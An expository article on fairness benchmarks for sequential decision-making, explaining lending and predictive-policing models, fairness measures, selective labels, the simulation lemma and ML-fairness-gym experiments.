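# Fairness benchmarks for sequential decision-making: what simulated environments can show about reinforcement learning in the real world

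## Sequential decisions, fairness measures and kinds of claim

Fairness benchmarks for sequential decision-making are shared simulated environments in which researchers test how a rule for repeated decisions treats different groups over time. The standard example is a bank that lends for many years to two groups whose credit scores are initially distributed differently. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's score and makes the next loan easier to get, while defaulting lowers the score and loses the bank money. Each year's decisions therefore affect the scores of the next year's applicants, and a rule that looks fair on one day's applications may widen or narrow the gap between the groups over a decade. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) set out the version of this example that later simulators build on.

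The bank's interests can conflict with the borrower's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a repaid loan earns the bank 10 and adds 50 points to the borrower's score, while a default costs the bank 40 and takes away 100 points. An applicant with a 70% chance of repaying can expect to gain 5 points from a loan (0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100), but the bank can expect to lose 5 (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40). A bank that maximises profit therefore refuses the loan. If a refusal leaves the score unchanged, as Liu and colleagues assume, the applicant can return next year with the same score and be refused again.

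The usual mathematical form for such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions and the one-step dynamics, which are the probabilities of each next state and reward given the present state and action. In the lending example from *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024), the states are income levels, the actions are accept and reject, and the reward is the bank's profit. A policy is the bank's rule for picking an action in each state, such as "lend to anyone with a score above 620". "Markov" refers to the strong assumption that, given the present state, the past has no further bearing on what comes next.

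A policy's return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. At a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a profit of 100 three steps from now counts as 72.9. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a policy with a high return by trial and error, without starting from a full description of the dynamics. As Reuel and Ma (2024) explain in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, an action in an MDP affects both the immediate reward and the states that the decision-maker can reach later. Researchers therefore speak of long-term fairness, which they judge over a whole run of decisions rather than at one step.

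### The measures, on one table

Take twenty applicants, ten from each group, and suppose for the moment that someone knows which of them would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10 | 10 |
| Would repay a loan | 8 | 4 |
| Would repay, and got a loan | 6 | 3 |
| Would default, and got a loan | 0 | 1 |
| Approval rate | 6/10 = 60% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Recall | 6/8 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |

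Demographic parity means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, and this bank fails it by 20 percentage points. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of people who got a loan among those who would have repaid it. Equal opportunity means equal recall across groups, and the bank meets it exactly. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced this criterion and explains it with the same example, that people who pay back their loans should have had an equal chance of getting one.

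The two criteria conflict whenever repayment rates differ between the groups. To reach parity by lending more to group B, the bank must make two further loans there, but only one good borrower remains, so at least one loan will go to someone who defaults. If the bank does find the good borrower, recall in group B rises to 100% and equal opportunity fails. Hardt and colleagues object to parity partly because even a bank that foresaw every repayment, and so lent to eight people in A and four in B, would violate it. They add that a bank could satisfy parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Over many rounds the careless choices would hurt the borrowers as well, because each default lowers a score. A weakness of equal opportunity is that it takes the number of good borrowers in each group as given, so a bank can satisfy it without reducing the difference between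 eight and four, which its own past lending may have helped to produce.

Papers on reinforcement learning also use "demographic parity" in a second sense. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, define it as requiring that the expected returns for any two groups differ by no more than a small margin. If the reward is the bank's profit, this condition equalises what the bank earns from the groups, not the rates at which it lends to them. With the invented profits above, the bank in the table earns 60 from group A and loses 10 on group B. Gohar and colleagues describe one way to avoid this mismatch, which is to use a separate reward function for the applicants and compare what each group receives.

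The credit gap is the distance between the two groups' credit score distributions at the end of a simulated run, so calculating it requires a run of decisions rather than a single table. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues compute it as a Kantorovich distance, which is the smallest average number of points people's scores would have to shift to turn one group's distribution into the other's. A difference in averages can miss large differences between the distributions. If everyone in group A has a score of 600, while half of group B have 500 and half have 700, the averages are equal but the Kantorovich distance is 100. Srinivasan (2020) uses "credit gap" for the difference in average credit in *ML-fairness-gym*, Google's post announcing its toolkit for simulating problems of this kind, so readers have to check which measure a paper reports.

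All of these are stand-ins for something else. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what its users take it to measure. A credit score is supposed to reflect how likely someone is to repay, but Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues point out that people can have a low score merely because their credit history is short. In criminal justice, *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) lists re-arrest and failure to appear in court as proxies for recidivism, and re-arrest depends on where the police are as well as on who offends. Lending simulators also differ on what happens to a borrower who defaults. In Liu and colleagues' model, the borrower's credit score falls. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) tracks wealth instead, and a defaulter ends up no poorer than before. A policy that makes many risky loans would therefore look harmful to borrowers when judged by credit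 score but harmless when judged by wealth.

### Why a fixed test set is a poor judge

The usual way to check a classifier is to compute the measures on a test set held back from the data. The bank cannot do this for all its applicants, because its files record outcomes only for the people it lent to: six repayments in group A, and three repayments and one default in group B. Researchers call this problem selective labels. One of the six people the bank refused in group B would have repaid, but the files would look the same if none of them would have, or all six. Without further assumptions, recall could be anything from 33% (3/9) to 100% (3/3) in group B and from 60% to 100% in group A, so the bank cannot tell whether it satisfies equal opportunity.

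The problem also arises outside banking. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a judge who detains a defendant cannot then see whether that person would have come back to court. Analysts cannot simply leave out the refused applicants, because the model would then be tested on a different population from the one on which it will operate. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that such testing can be highly misleading, particularly for measures of fairness.

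Some methods partly correct for the missing outcomes of refused applicants. Lenders often use "reject inference", which estimates these outcomes by reweighting or extrapolating from the accepted applicants. Its accuracy depends on how closely the refused applicants resemble the accepted ones. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses disagreements among decision-makers. Where a strict loan officer would have refused an applicant, a lenient one may have approved a similar applicant, whose outcome is then recorded. This seems a sounder source of information, though it requires officers who differ in strictness and see comparable applicants.

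Even if the bank somehow filled in every missing outcome, the test set would still describe only the people who applied under the old policy. Palit and colleagues build their simulator around this point. In it, a group's application rate responds to the approvals the group has seen, so a group that the bank keeps refusing gradually stops applying, and the bank has less data from which to learn a fair policy for that group. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues model a similar withdrawal, caused by repeated unjust denials and by what happens to applicants' peers. Both works are simulations, so they show how withdrawal could operate but not how often real applicants give up.

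A fairness measure can improve simply because refused applicants stop applying. Suppose the six people the bank refused in group B, one of whom would have repaid, do not come back. Next year's applicants from that group are the four earlier borrowers, and if the bank lends to the three who repaid, its recall in group B rises from 75% to 100%. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) treats the general case, in which a predictor appears fair on the data used to build it and then changes the population to which it applies. Historical credit data are little help in studying this effect. Palit and colleagues describe such datasets as snapshots under a single acceptance rule, with no repeated interaction and no variation in policy, both of which are needed to learn how people respond to a change of policy.

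### Why simulate

The direct remedy would be to test the candidate policies on real borrowers, but this would be slow because each loan takes time to repay and a whole group's scores shift only after many rounds of loans. A live trial at one bank would also produce only one sequence of outcomes, whereas Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues evaluate each method on fifty runs of a lending simulation, each with 10,000 steps and one applicant per step.

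Testing lending policies on real people can also harm them. Palit and colleagues argue that measuring long-term damage to a protected group means deploying rules that one expects to fail, which they consider ethically indefensible and incompatible with fair-lending regulation. Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse because it learns partly by making errors, and each error here is a default on someone's record or a refusal to someone who would have repaid. The argument is weaker against a cautious trial of a policy that everyone expects to help, but such a trial cannot provide the results for worse policies that a comparison also needs.

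A simulation harms nobody and can supply the labels missing from real data. Because the programmer writes the dynamics, the program can compute whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and so can calculate recall exactly. ML-fairness-gym's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* lists this among the advantages over ordinary datasets, but warns that experiments on simulated data should supplement tests on real data, not replace them. An environment is a simulated world with fixed dynamics, and a toy environment is one kept deliberately simple to isolate one or two effects. A benchmark is a shared set of environments and measures on which different teams compare their methods.

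### Three kinds of claim

Suppose a simulated bank lends for 10,000 steps under policy X and again under policy Y, and the groups' recall ends up 5 percentage points apart under X and 20 points apart under Y. Someone might use this result to support three different claims, each of which depends on different assumptions.

The most modest claim is one of possibility, that a policy like Y can produce a gap of 20 points under the stated assumptions. This requires that the program do what its description states and that the gap be more than an accident of one random draw, but it does not require realistic dynamics. Such a claim can still refute a general belief. Liu and colleagues tested the conventional wisdom that fairness criteria promote the long-term well-being of the groups they are meant to protect, and one coherent counterexample is enough to show that this is not a general law. It does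 not show whether any actual bank resembles the world of the counterexample.

A ranking claim is a claim that one method is fairer or more useful than another. Supporting it within one environment requires the same measure, comparable effort spent on tuning each method, and enough runs to rule out luck. If the claim is about the methods in general, the ranking must also hold under reasonable changes to the settings and the measure, including a switch from step-by-step measures to ones summed over time. ML-fairness-gym cautions that a policy with good outcomes under some parameters and starting conditions may have very different outcomes under others.

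A simulator can still rank policies correctly when it is fairly inaccurate. If it overstates defaults about equally for every policy, X may well stay ahead. Errors are dangerous when they favour one policy over another. For instance, an environment in which refused applicants always return leaves out the loss of applicants whom a strict policy would drive away and a lenient policy would mostly keep. There is some reason to worry about such errors, because *Fair ranking* (2022) reports that offline experiments on recommender systems do not always predict the results of longer simulations or of live trials in which different users get different versions.

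The most demanding kind of claim is about a deployed system, for example that X will be fair at a real bank, or that it will hold the gap there to about 5 points. The simulated dynamics must match how real borrowers respond, and for the second claim they must match in size as well as direction. The starting population has to resemble the bank's own applicants, the measure needs construct validity, and staff have to apply the policy as the model assumes. Events outside the model must also not outweigh the effect, and Liu and colleagues think it plausible that over longer periods economic background conditions would matter more than the bank's choices. *FairSense* (2025), which presents a tool for simulating long-term fairness, describes such simulation as "what-if" analysis whose validity depends on the fidelity of the environment model.

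ML-fairness-gym's developers answer "Yes and no" when asked whether its results apply to the real world, and they advise users to treat simulated patterns as things to look for in real settings, alongside field tests. A claim about a deployed system therefore also needs evidence from outside the simulator, either recorded outcomes or a trial. More runs of the same program would estimate the 5 and the 20 more precisely, but would not show whether real borrowers behave like the simulated ones.

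## What mathematical models prove about fairness over time

A simulation run gives a result for one set of parameter values, whereas a theorem covers every set that satisfies its assumptions. Theorems are therefore well suited to showing that an effect is possible, and some also give the exact condition under which it occurs. But people can usually solve only very simple models. Most of the models below have two groups, one score or count per group, and a decision-maker who considers only the current round.

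### One round of lending

In the model of Liu and colleagues, each group has its own distribution of credit scores, and someone with score x repays a loan with probability ρ(x). The bank earns u₊ if the loan is repaid and loses u₋ if the borrower defaults, so it expects to earn u₊ρ(x) − u₋(1 − ρ(x)) on a loan at score x. The borrower's score rises by c₊ after repayment and falls by c₋ after default, an expected change of Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) − c₋(1 − ρ(x)). A group's outcome is the expected change in its average score, the sum of π(x)τ(x)Δ(x) over all scores, where π(x) is the share of the group with score x and τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan.

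In their experiments on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, Liu and colleagues assumed that a repayment raises a borrower's score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. A borrower who repays with probability p therefore gains 75p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 2/3. The bank needs a higher repayment probability to make a profit. In one version, a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, so it breaks even at 80%. In another, the ratio is ten and the break-even point is about 91%.

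The effect on the whole group depends on how far down the list of scores the bank lends. For example, a hypothetical group with the same score changes might have five equal parts, whose members repay with probabilities of 90%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%.

| Share of the group that gets loans | Repayment probability in the last fifth added | Average score change in that fifth | Change in the whole group's average score |
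|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +7.5 | +12.0 |
| 60% | 60% | −15.0 | +9.0 |
| 80% | 50% | −37.5 | +1.5 |
| 100% | 40% | −60.0 | −10.5 |

Liu and colleagues call the graph of the last column against the first the outcome curve. It rises while the bank is adding people who gain on average and falls when it adds people who lose. A profit-maximising bank with a break-even point of 80% stops after the first fifth of the group, and the group gains 10.5 points. If something pushes the bank to lend to between 20% and 50% of the group, the group gains more than 10.5 points. Between 50% and 82.5%, it still gains, but less than under profit-maximising lending, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. Beyond 82.5%, its average score falls, which they call active harm.

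Their main result is that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, depending on the score distributions, group sizes and payoffs. A bank that maximises profit cannot cause a decline, provided that its break-even point is above the borrower's. This guarantee is weak, because a bank could meet it by lending to nobody in a group, which would leave the group's average unchanged.

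Parity can harm borrowers in a smaller group because their defaults have less effect on the bank's total profit. A bank that must approve both groups at the same rate makes the most profit by raising that rate until the repayment probabilities of the two marginal applicants, weighted by group size, average to the bank's break-even point. Liu and colleagues' experiments use a population that is 82% white and 18% Black. If the marginal white applicant repays with probability 85% and the bank needs 80%, the marginal Black applicant repays with a probability of only 57% (0.82 × 0.85 + 0.18 × 0.57 ≈ 0.80), well below the borrower's break-even point of 67%. With groups of equal size, the figure would be 75%, and the marginal loan would help the borrower.

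On the credit data, parity lowered the Black group's average score when a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, but not when it cost ten times the profit, because a stricter bank lends less to everyone and the common lending rate is lower. Equal opportunity caused no decline at either ratio, but Liu and colleagues also found settings in which it harms a group that parity would help. Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. For example, if 30% of disadvantaged group A have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 5% chance, while 60% of group B have an 85% chance and the rest have a 70% chance, a bank that requires an 80% chance lends to 30% of A and 60% of B. Yet its recall, the share of people who would repay that receive loans, is 89% in A and 65% in B. To equalise recall, the bank may turn away good borrowers in A.

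Two of the assumptions bias these results against fairness constraints. The first is that the bank knows everyone's score accurately. Liu and colleagues show that if the bank systematically underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it lends that group too little, and a constraint helps in a wider range of cases. The second is that a refusal does no harm. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* that going without a loan could itself cause financial trouble. If a refusal lowered an applicant's score by 50 points, a loan would be better than a refusal for anyone with a repayment probability above 44%, and many of the loans that parity adds would change from harmful to helpful.

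Liu and colleagues also suggest dropping the constraints and directly maximising the disadvantaged group's average score, while capping the profit the bank gives up. In the invented group above, that would mean lending to 40% if the cap allowed it. The suggestion is sensible if the bank knows how loans change scores, but that is hard to know. The lending environment in ML-fairness-gym, described in the next section, repeats a similar lending round many times.

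### Patrols that follow their own records

A bank doesn't learn whether the people it refuses would have repaid a loan, and police discover little of the crime in areas they don't patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when software uses records of discovered crime to decide where to send officers next. It represents the records as an urn with red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines where the only officer goes, and the ball goes back in the urn. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour is added. No ball is added for the other area, however much crime it had that day.

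Suppose first that the two areas have the same crime rate. The share of red balls then settles at a random level, drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run split is equally likely. If there are 609 and 379, the numbers of past incidents in the two Oakland areas with the most records, the split would stay close to 62 to 38 instead of moving to the even split that would match the equal crime rates.

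Chance plays a similar role in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), which models repeated selection on merit. Two groups that start out equal and face fair selection rules can still become unequal, because competition for scarce places magnifies small leads and each generation passes its advantages to the next. Even if the groups later reach parity, they can become unequal again.

If an officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, then in the limit every patrol goes to B, with probability 1. When the urn holds equal numbers of each colour, B produces an average of 11 new records for every 10 from A. Once the urn itself stands at 11 to 10, the ratio of new records rises to 121 to 100, because B now gets more visits as well as more discoveries per visit. This happens whenever the crime rates differ, however slightly, and only police discoveries enter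 the records.

The urn can take a very long time to approach this limit, however. Ignoring chance, an urn with ten balls of each colour and these discovery rates would need roughly 30,000 recorded crimes to reach a ratio of two to one, which would take about 800 years at one visit a day. The drift is faster when the areas differ more in crime. Discarding old records also speeds it up, because each new ball has more effect in a smaller urn. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland areas, one of which they estimated had about 30% more drug crime than the other, and gave each ball a 1% chance of being removed after every round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn moved towards sending every patrol to the area with more drug crime, although the correct share for that area was 57%.

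Including residents' reports can make the long-run error smaller than the headline result suggests. If reports carry half the weight and reflect true crime in both areas, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives B a long-run share of 53.6% in the 10-and-11 example, where the correct share is 52.4%. For the two Oakland areas, it gives 60% instead of 57%. These errors are small, but the calculation assumes that people report crime at its true rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

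Ensign and colleagues also prove that a simple filter removes the bias from discoveries. If the software sends officers to A on 90% of days, it should discard 90% of the discoveries from A and 10% of those from B, so that the remaining records grow in proportion to crime. The filter works only if patrols discover crime at a rate that tracks the true rate. They tried it on PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles and elsewhere were using. PredPol's split of patrols varied widely from run to run without the filter but hovered around the correct value with it. The urn model therefore reproduces PredPol's failure to find the right split, but not its detailed behaviour. The field trial in a later section is a better guide to what real patrols do.

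### Decisions that help and decisions that discourage

*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) extends the lending problem to many rounds. The model tracks the share of each group that is qualified, for instance able to repay. In each round, the bank sees only a feature such as a credit score and maximises that round's profit, with or without a fairness constraint. A person's probability of being qualified in the next round depends on their group, whether they were qualified before and whether the bank accepted them, which gives four probabilities for each group.

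The effect of a constraint depends largely on whether acceptance raises or lowers people's chances of being qualified in the next round. Acceptance may give people resources and encouragement, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect, or it may give them less reason to make an effort, which they call "lack of motivation". Suppose a hypothetical bank accepts 80% of qualified and 30% of unqualified applicants, then loosens its policy to accept 90% and 50%. If acceptance raises the chance of being qualified in the next round from 70% to 90% for qualified applicants and from 20% to 40% for unqualified ones, the group's qualification rate settles at 65% under the strict policy and 71% under the loose one. If acceptance instead lowers the chances from 90% to 70% and from 40% to 20%, the rate settles at 57% under the strict policy and 52% under the loose one.

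In the full model, the bank's threshold also moves as the qualification rates change, but the direction of the effect stays the same. Zhang and colleagues consider two groups whose scores reflect qualification in the same way but whose members respond differently to decisions. They prove that parity and equal opportunity never widen the long-run gap if the leg-up effect dominates in both groups, and never narrow it if lack of motivation dominates in both. The group that is behind doesn't overtake the other in either case.

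The results are less consistent when the groups respond alike but their scores reflect qualification differently. Suppose unqualified people in one group tend to have lower scores than unqualified people in the other. If the leg-up effect dominates and good loans are profitable enough, equal opportunity still narrows the gap, while parity may narrow or reverse it. If two groups would have ended up equal without any constraint, but their scores reflect qualification differently, imposing either constraint makes them unequal.

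These comparisons assume that each group has a single long-run qualification rate. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds when decisions have only a limited influence on qualification, but even then the rates may oscillate without settling. In a simulation that started from reoffending data, they tried 125 sets of probabilities for each pattern of response. When lack of motivation was dominant and there was no fairness constraint, the rates oscillated in 29% of the sets.

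In Liu and colleagues' lending model, a loan helps people who repay and hurts people who default, while a refusal changes nothing. This is roughly one of the mixed cases, for which Zhang and colleagues warn that slight changes in the assumptions may reverse the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues' own simulations assume a leg-up effect, which helps to explain why two papers that start from the same credit scores leave such different impressions of demographic parity. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, parity could lower the Black group's average score, while in Zhang and colleagues' simulations it generally left the groups more equal than equal opportunity did. Liu and colleagues also measure the level of a group's score, whereas Zhang and colleagues measure the gap between groups. Both teams took the starting population from data but chose the dynamics themselves.

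Finding out which effect dominates among real borrowers requires data. Zhang and colleagues cite research on group lending in which training and leadership made borrowers more willing to repay, which gives some support for the leg-up effect. They also concede that the probabilities can be extremely hard to measure.

### When a fairer policy costs the lender less

Fairness usually reduces a bank's profit when both are measured on today's applicants. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines when this trade-off disappears once the lending policy has changed the applicants. Suppose a bank gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so that it breaks even on an applicant with an 80% probability of repaying. Suppose also that repaying a first loan would raise this applicant's probability of repaying a second to 88%. The bank's expected profit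 on the second loan would then be 0.88 − 4 × 0.12 = 0.4. If the applicant defaults on the first loan, the bank refuses the next application and loses nothing more. Making the first loan therefore gives the bank an expected profit of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 in the next round, while an applicant it refuses stays at 80% and offers no expected profit.

Their theorem generalizes this to a bank that puts some weight on the losses of the worse-off group, such as how often its members are refused. It requires that accepting a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point leave that person costing the bank less, on average, than a refusal would. Under this condition, giving fairness no weight or only a small weight is never the best choice. Some larger weight does at least as well for both the bank and the worse-off group after deployment, and strictly better for one of them. If the bank's losses come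 only from loans it makes, the condition holds whenever repayment raises scores.

The result is weaker for a bank that has to equalise refusal rates, as demographic parity requires, because the bank can do so partly by refusing more people in the advantaged group. The result then holds only if the gain on one group outweighs the loss on the other. The gain was too small in an experiment on credit data with a population that was 88% white, and the bank's losses after deployment were lowest when it ignored fairness. Valdrighi and colleagues also count only the bank's results in the round after scores have changed, which leaves out the cost of the extra loans that changed them. That cost is negligible close to the break-even point, but it may not be in their experiment with Liu and colleagues' score changes and a 50-point penalty for refusal. There, the smallest weight to which the theorem's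 conclusion did not apply lowered the score threshold for Black applicants from about 655 to about 580.

According to the same paper, a lender that measures its success by accuracy instead of profit can improve its record by making borrowers worse off. When it lends to people who are likely to default, their scores fall, and it can then refuse them correctly. In an extreme test, where a default lowered a borrower's score by 150 points and repayment did not raise it, the lender's accuracy after deployment improved as the average qualification of Black applicants fell.

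### From the model to the world

All these theorems take the dynamics as known, but in practice somebody has to estimate them. A result called the simulation lemma limits how far a policy's value in an estimated model can be from its value in the real process. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original lemma and then the tightest possible version. Both concern two MDPs with the same states, actions and discount factor γ, and with rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose that, in every state, the simulator's expected reward is wrong by at most ε, and that it puts at most a share m of the probability on the wrong next states. For any policy, the original lemma limits the error in the expected return to

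ε/(1 − γ) + γm/(1 − γ)²

and the tight version limits it to

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε)/(1 − γ(1 − m)).

At a discount factor of 0.99, returns lie between 0 and 100. If the simulator's rewards are exactly right but it misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the original lemma guarantees only that the error is at most 99, which is close to useless. The tight version lowers that bound to 49.7, about half the scale.

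Small errors in a simulator can hide a large gap between two groups if they lower one group's return and raise the other's. Suppose each person receives a reward of 1 for every step with access to credit, and future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. In reality, everyone in group A always has access and nobody in group B ever does, so the returns are 100 and 0. In the simulator, people in A have a 1% chance at each step of losing access for good, and people in B have a 1% chance of gaining it for good. The simulated returns are 50.3 and 49.7. The policy looks almost perfectly fair in the simulator, although the real gap is as large as it can be and no transition probability is off by more than one percentage point.

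This is a worst case, which requires errors that push the same way at every step, towards states that nobody ever leaves. If people in group A really have a 10% chance of losing access at each step and a 10% chance of regaining it, a simulator that uses 11% for the loss gives a return of 50.0 instead of 52.4, a far smaller error from the same one-point mistake. The worst case would also be easy to detect in long records, because after 100 steps 63% of group A would have lost access in the simulator and nobody would have in reality. A shorter horizon also lowers the tight bound, which for a 1% error is about 8% of the scale at a discount factor of 0.9.

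The lemma is nonetheless a poor basis for a guarantee. At a discount factor of 0.99, it guarantees that a simulated gap is within 5 points of the real one only if the simulator misplaces no more than about 0.026% of the probability at each step. If one borrower in ten defaults at a given score, estimating that rate so closely would take more than a million loans at that score, and Liu and colleagues' data set has about 300,000 scores in total. Choosing between policies is harder still, because the policy that does best in the simulator can do worse in the real world than the best policy there by up to twice the bound.

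The lemma also covers only returns, not recall, which is a ratio and is subject to selective labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers a lender that fills in the missing outcomes with predictions. An algorithm can then exploit prediction errors to shrink the observed gap without changing the true gap. The paper gives conditions that are enough to keep the true gap below a chosen limit, including keeping the observed gap to half that limit. To guarantee a limit of 10 percentage points this way, a lender has to aim for an observed gap of 5 and also control refusal rates and prediction errors in each group.

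Errors may also affect fairness more than profit. Creager and colleagues ran Liu and colleagues' model for many steps and replaced each group's repayment probabilities with a single set for both groups. The bank's profit changed little, but the changes in the groups' scores were more sensitive to the error, especially when the simulation also used the wrong probabilities to generate repayments. This was one simulation of one kind of error, but it suggests that a simulator could predict a bank's profits well but borrowers' outcomes poorly.

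The theorems show that some outcomes are possible and that others follow under certain conditions. Parity can lower a group's average score, for example, and an urn model of police discoveries will produce a runaway feedback loop if crime rates differ. Applying these results to a particular bank or police force requires checking the assumptions there, and some are much easier to check than others. A bank can find its break-even point in its own accounts, and credit bureaus can see how scores change after a repayment or a default. The effect of a refusal is harder to isolate, because people whom banks refuse differ from those they accept. Checking whether patrols discover crime in proportion to its true rate requires a measure of crime that does not come from the police. The probabilities in Zhang and colleagues' model are probably the hardest to estimate. That would require following qualified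 and unqualified people after both acceptance and refusal, but because of selective labels, decision-makers don't observe which refused applicants were qualified.

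## ML-fairness-gym: how its simulated environments work and what they showed

Most of the proofs above assume a decision-maker that follows a simple rule and knows the true distributions. When a bank has to learn from its own loans, and each loan changes what it will learn next, the equations soon become too hard to solve, so researchers simulate the process. In *Fairness is not Static*, D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) argued that simulation should be a key tool of fairness research and released the ML-fairness-gym toolkit. They used it to recreate three published problems, in bank lending, college admissions and the allocation of attention. Atwood, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019) contributed a fourth, infectious disease control, in *Fair treatment allocations in social networks*.

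### Agents, environments and metrics

The toolkit builds on OpenAI Gym, a widely used software library for reinforcement learning. A simulation has an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which contains the state of the simulated world and the rules for how it changes. At each step the agent picks an action, the program updates the state, and the agent observes part of the new state. A metric is a separate piece of code that computes a quantity, such as each group's recall, from the history of the run.

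| Environment | What the agent decides | What the agent sees | What can change afterwards | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Whether to lend to one applicant | Credit score and group | The applicant's score | Credit gap, loans and recall by group |
| Attention allocation | How much attention each site gets | Incidents it discovers | The incident rate at each site | Incidents discovered and missed |
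| College admissions | Which test scores to accept | Scores that applicants may have paid to raise | How applicants respond to the rule | Accuracy, recall and the cost of getting in |
| Infectious disease | Whom to vaccinate | Everyone's health and contacts | Who is ill | Sick days by person and community |

None of the environments has a built-in definition of fairness. Researchers choose what the agent maximises and, separately, which metrics to judge it by. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data used in fairness research, notes that the groups are artificial. "Group 2" in the lending environment has no race or sex, and its disadvantage is lower starting scores.

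### One applicant, one step

The lending environment repeats the single round of Liu and colleagues' model many times, with one applicant per step. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues rewrote it for a newer software library and published their settings. Their version has 1,000 people in two groups of about equal size, with scores from 1 to 7. Someone with a score of 1 has a 30% chance of repaying, and each further point adds 10 percentage points. A repaid loan earns the bank 1 and raises the borrower's score by 1. A default costs the bank 1 and lowers the score by 1, and a refusal changes nothing.

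Suppose the program draws a member of group 2 with a score of 4. The bank sees the applicant's score and group but not whether they will repay, which the program decides at random with a 60% chance of repayment. A bank that maximises its profit on this step expects to earn 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it makes the loan. If the applicant repays, their score rises to 5 and their next loan will have a 70% chance of repayment. If they default, their score falls to 3, where the bank would expect only to break even on another loan. The applicant then returns to the pool. A run has 10,000 steps, so each person is drawn about ten times on average.

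A second default would lower the score to 2, where the bank expects to lose 0.2 on a loan. The bank would therefore refuse to lend, and because only a loan can change a score, it would keep refusing that person for the rest of the run. A model with a single round cannot show this effect. If the bank lends to everyone with a score of 3 or more and the run is long enough, about a third of the borrowers who start at 4 will fall to 2 before reaching 7.

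The bank in this example knows the repayment probabilities, but a bank that doesn't must estimate them from its own loans, which is difficult because of selective labels. In a demonstration that accompanies *Fairness is not Static*, the bank lends to everyone for the first 200 steps and then uses the results to find the most accurate threshold. Accuracy is a reasonable goal there because the bank loses as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. A real bank could collect data in the same way, but the defaults would harm both the bank and the borrowers.

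### What the lending experiments found

D'Amour and colleagues compared two agents over many steps. The max-reward agent sets the thresholds that maximize immediate profit, and the equal-opportunity agent maximizes immediate profit while keeping recall equal in the two groups. The code for the experiment gives the bank the true score distributions, so errors in estimating them don't explain the results.

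According to Srinivasan, the equal-opportunity agent sometimes set a lower threshold for group 2 than the max-reward agent would have. Group 2's scores then fell by more than group 1's, and the credit gap ended up wider than under the max-reward agent. But group 2 also received significantly more loans, so which agent treated it better depends on whether one judges by credit scores or by access to credit. The equal-opportunity constraint also equalized recall at every step but not in total, as a later section explains. Liu and colleagues' one-round analysis had already shown how extra loans can lower a group's scores, but the running total of loans and the gap in total recall appear only over several rounds.

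This is good evidence that equal opportunity can widen a credit gap, but weak evidence that it generally does. In Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues' version, the final gap was smaller under equal opportunity (2.71 points) than under a classifier that maximised profit (3.08). Adding a hidden personal trait that also affects repayment shrank both gaps, but the gap under equal opportunity was still smaller (2.24 against 2.56). Without that trait, the bank also earned more under equal opportunity (3,794 against 3,671), though the margins of error overlap slightly.

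The settings suggest how lending that looks excessive at first can narrow the gap over a long enough run. A single loan to someone with a score of 2 lowers the person's expected score to 1.8, which would count as harm in a one-round analysis. But scores cannot fall below 1, and each repayment makes a borrower more likely to repay the next loan. If the bank keeps lending to this person, the expected score is 2.4 after five loans and 3.1 after ten. The bank loses about 1.3 in total on the ten loans, so a bank that looks only one step ahead never makes them, and the person stays at 2.

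Harsher penalties for default would weaken this recovery. WhyNot, another collection of simulators, includes the one-round lending problem with Liu and colleagues' harsher settings. These put the bank's break-even point above the borrower's, so a constraint that makes the bank slightly more generous can help borrowers in the first round. In Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues' version, both break-even points are 50%, so every loan that the bank expects to lose money on also lowers the borrower's expected score at first, unless the borrower already has the lowest score.

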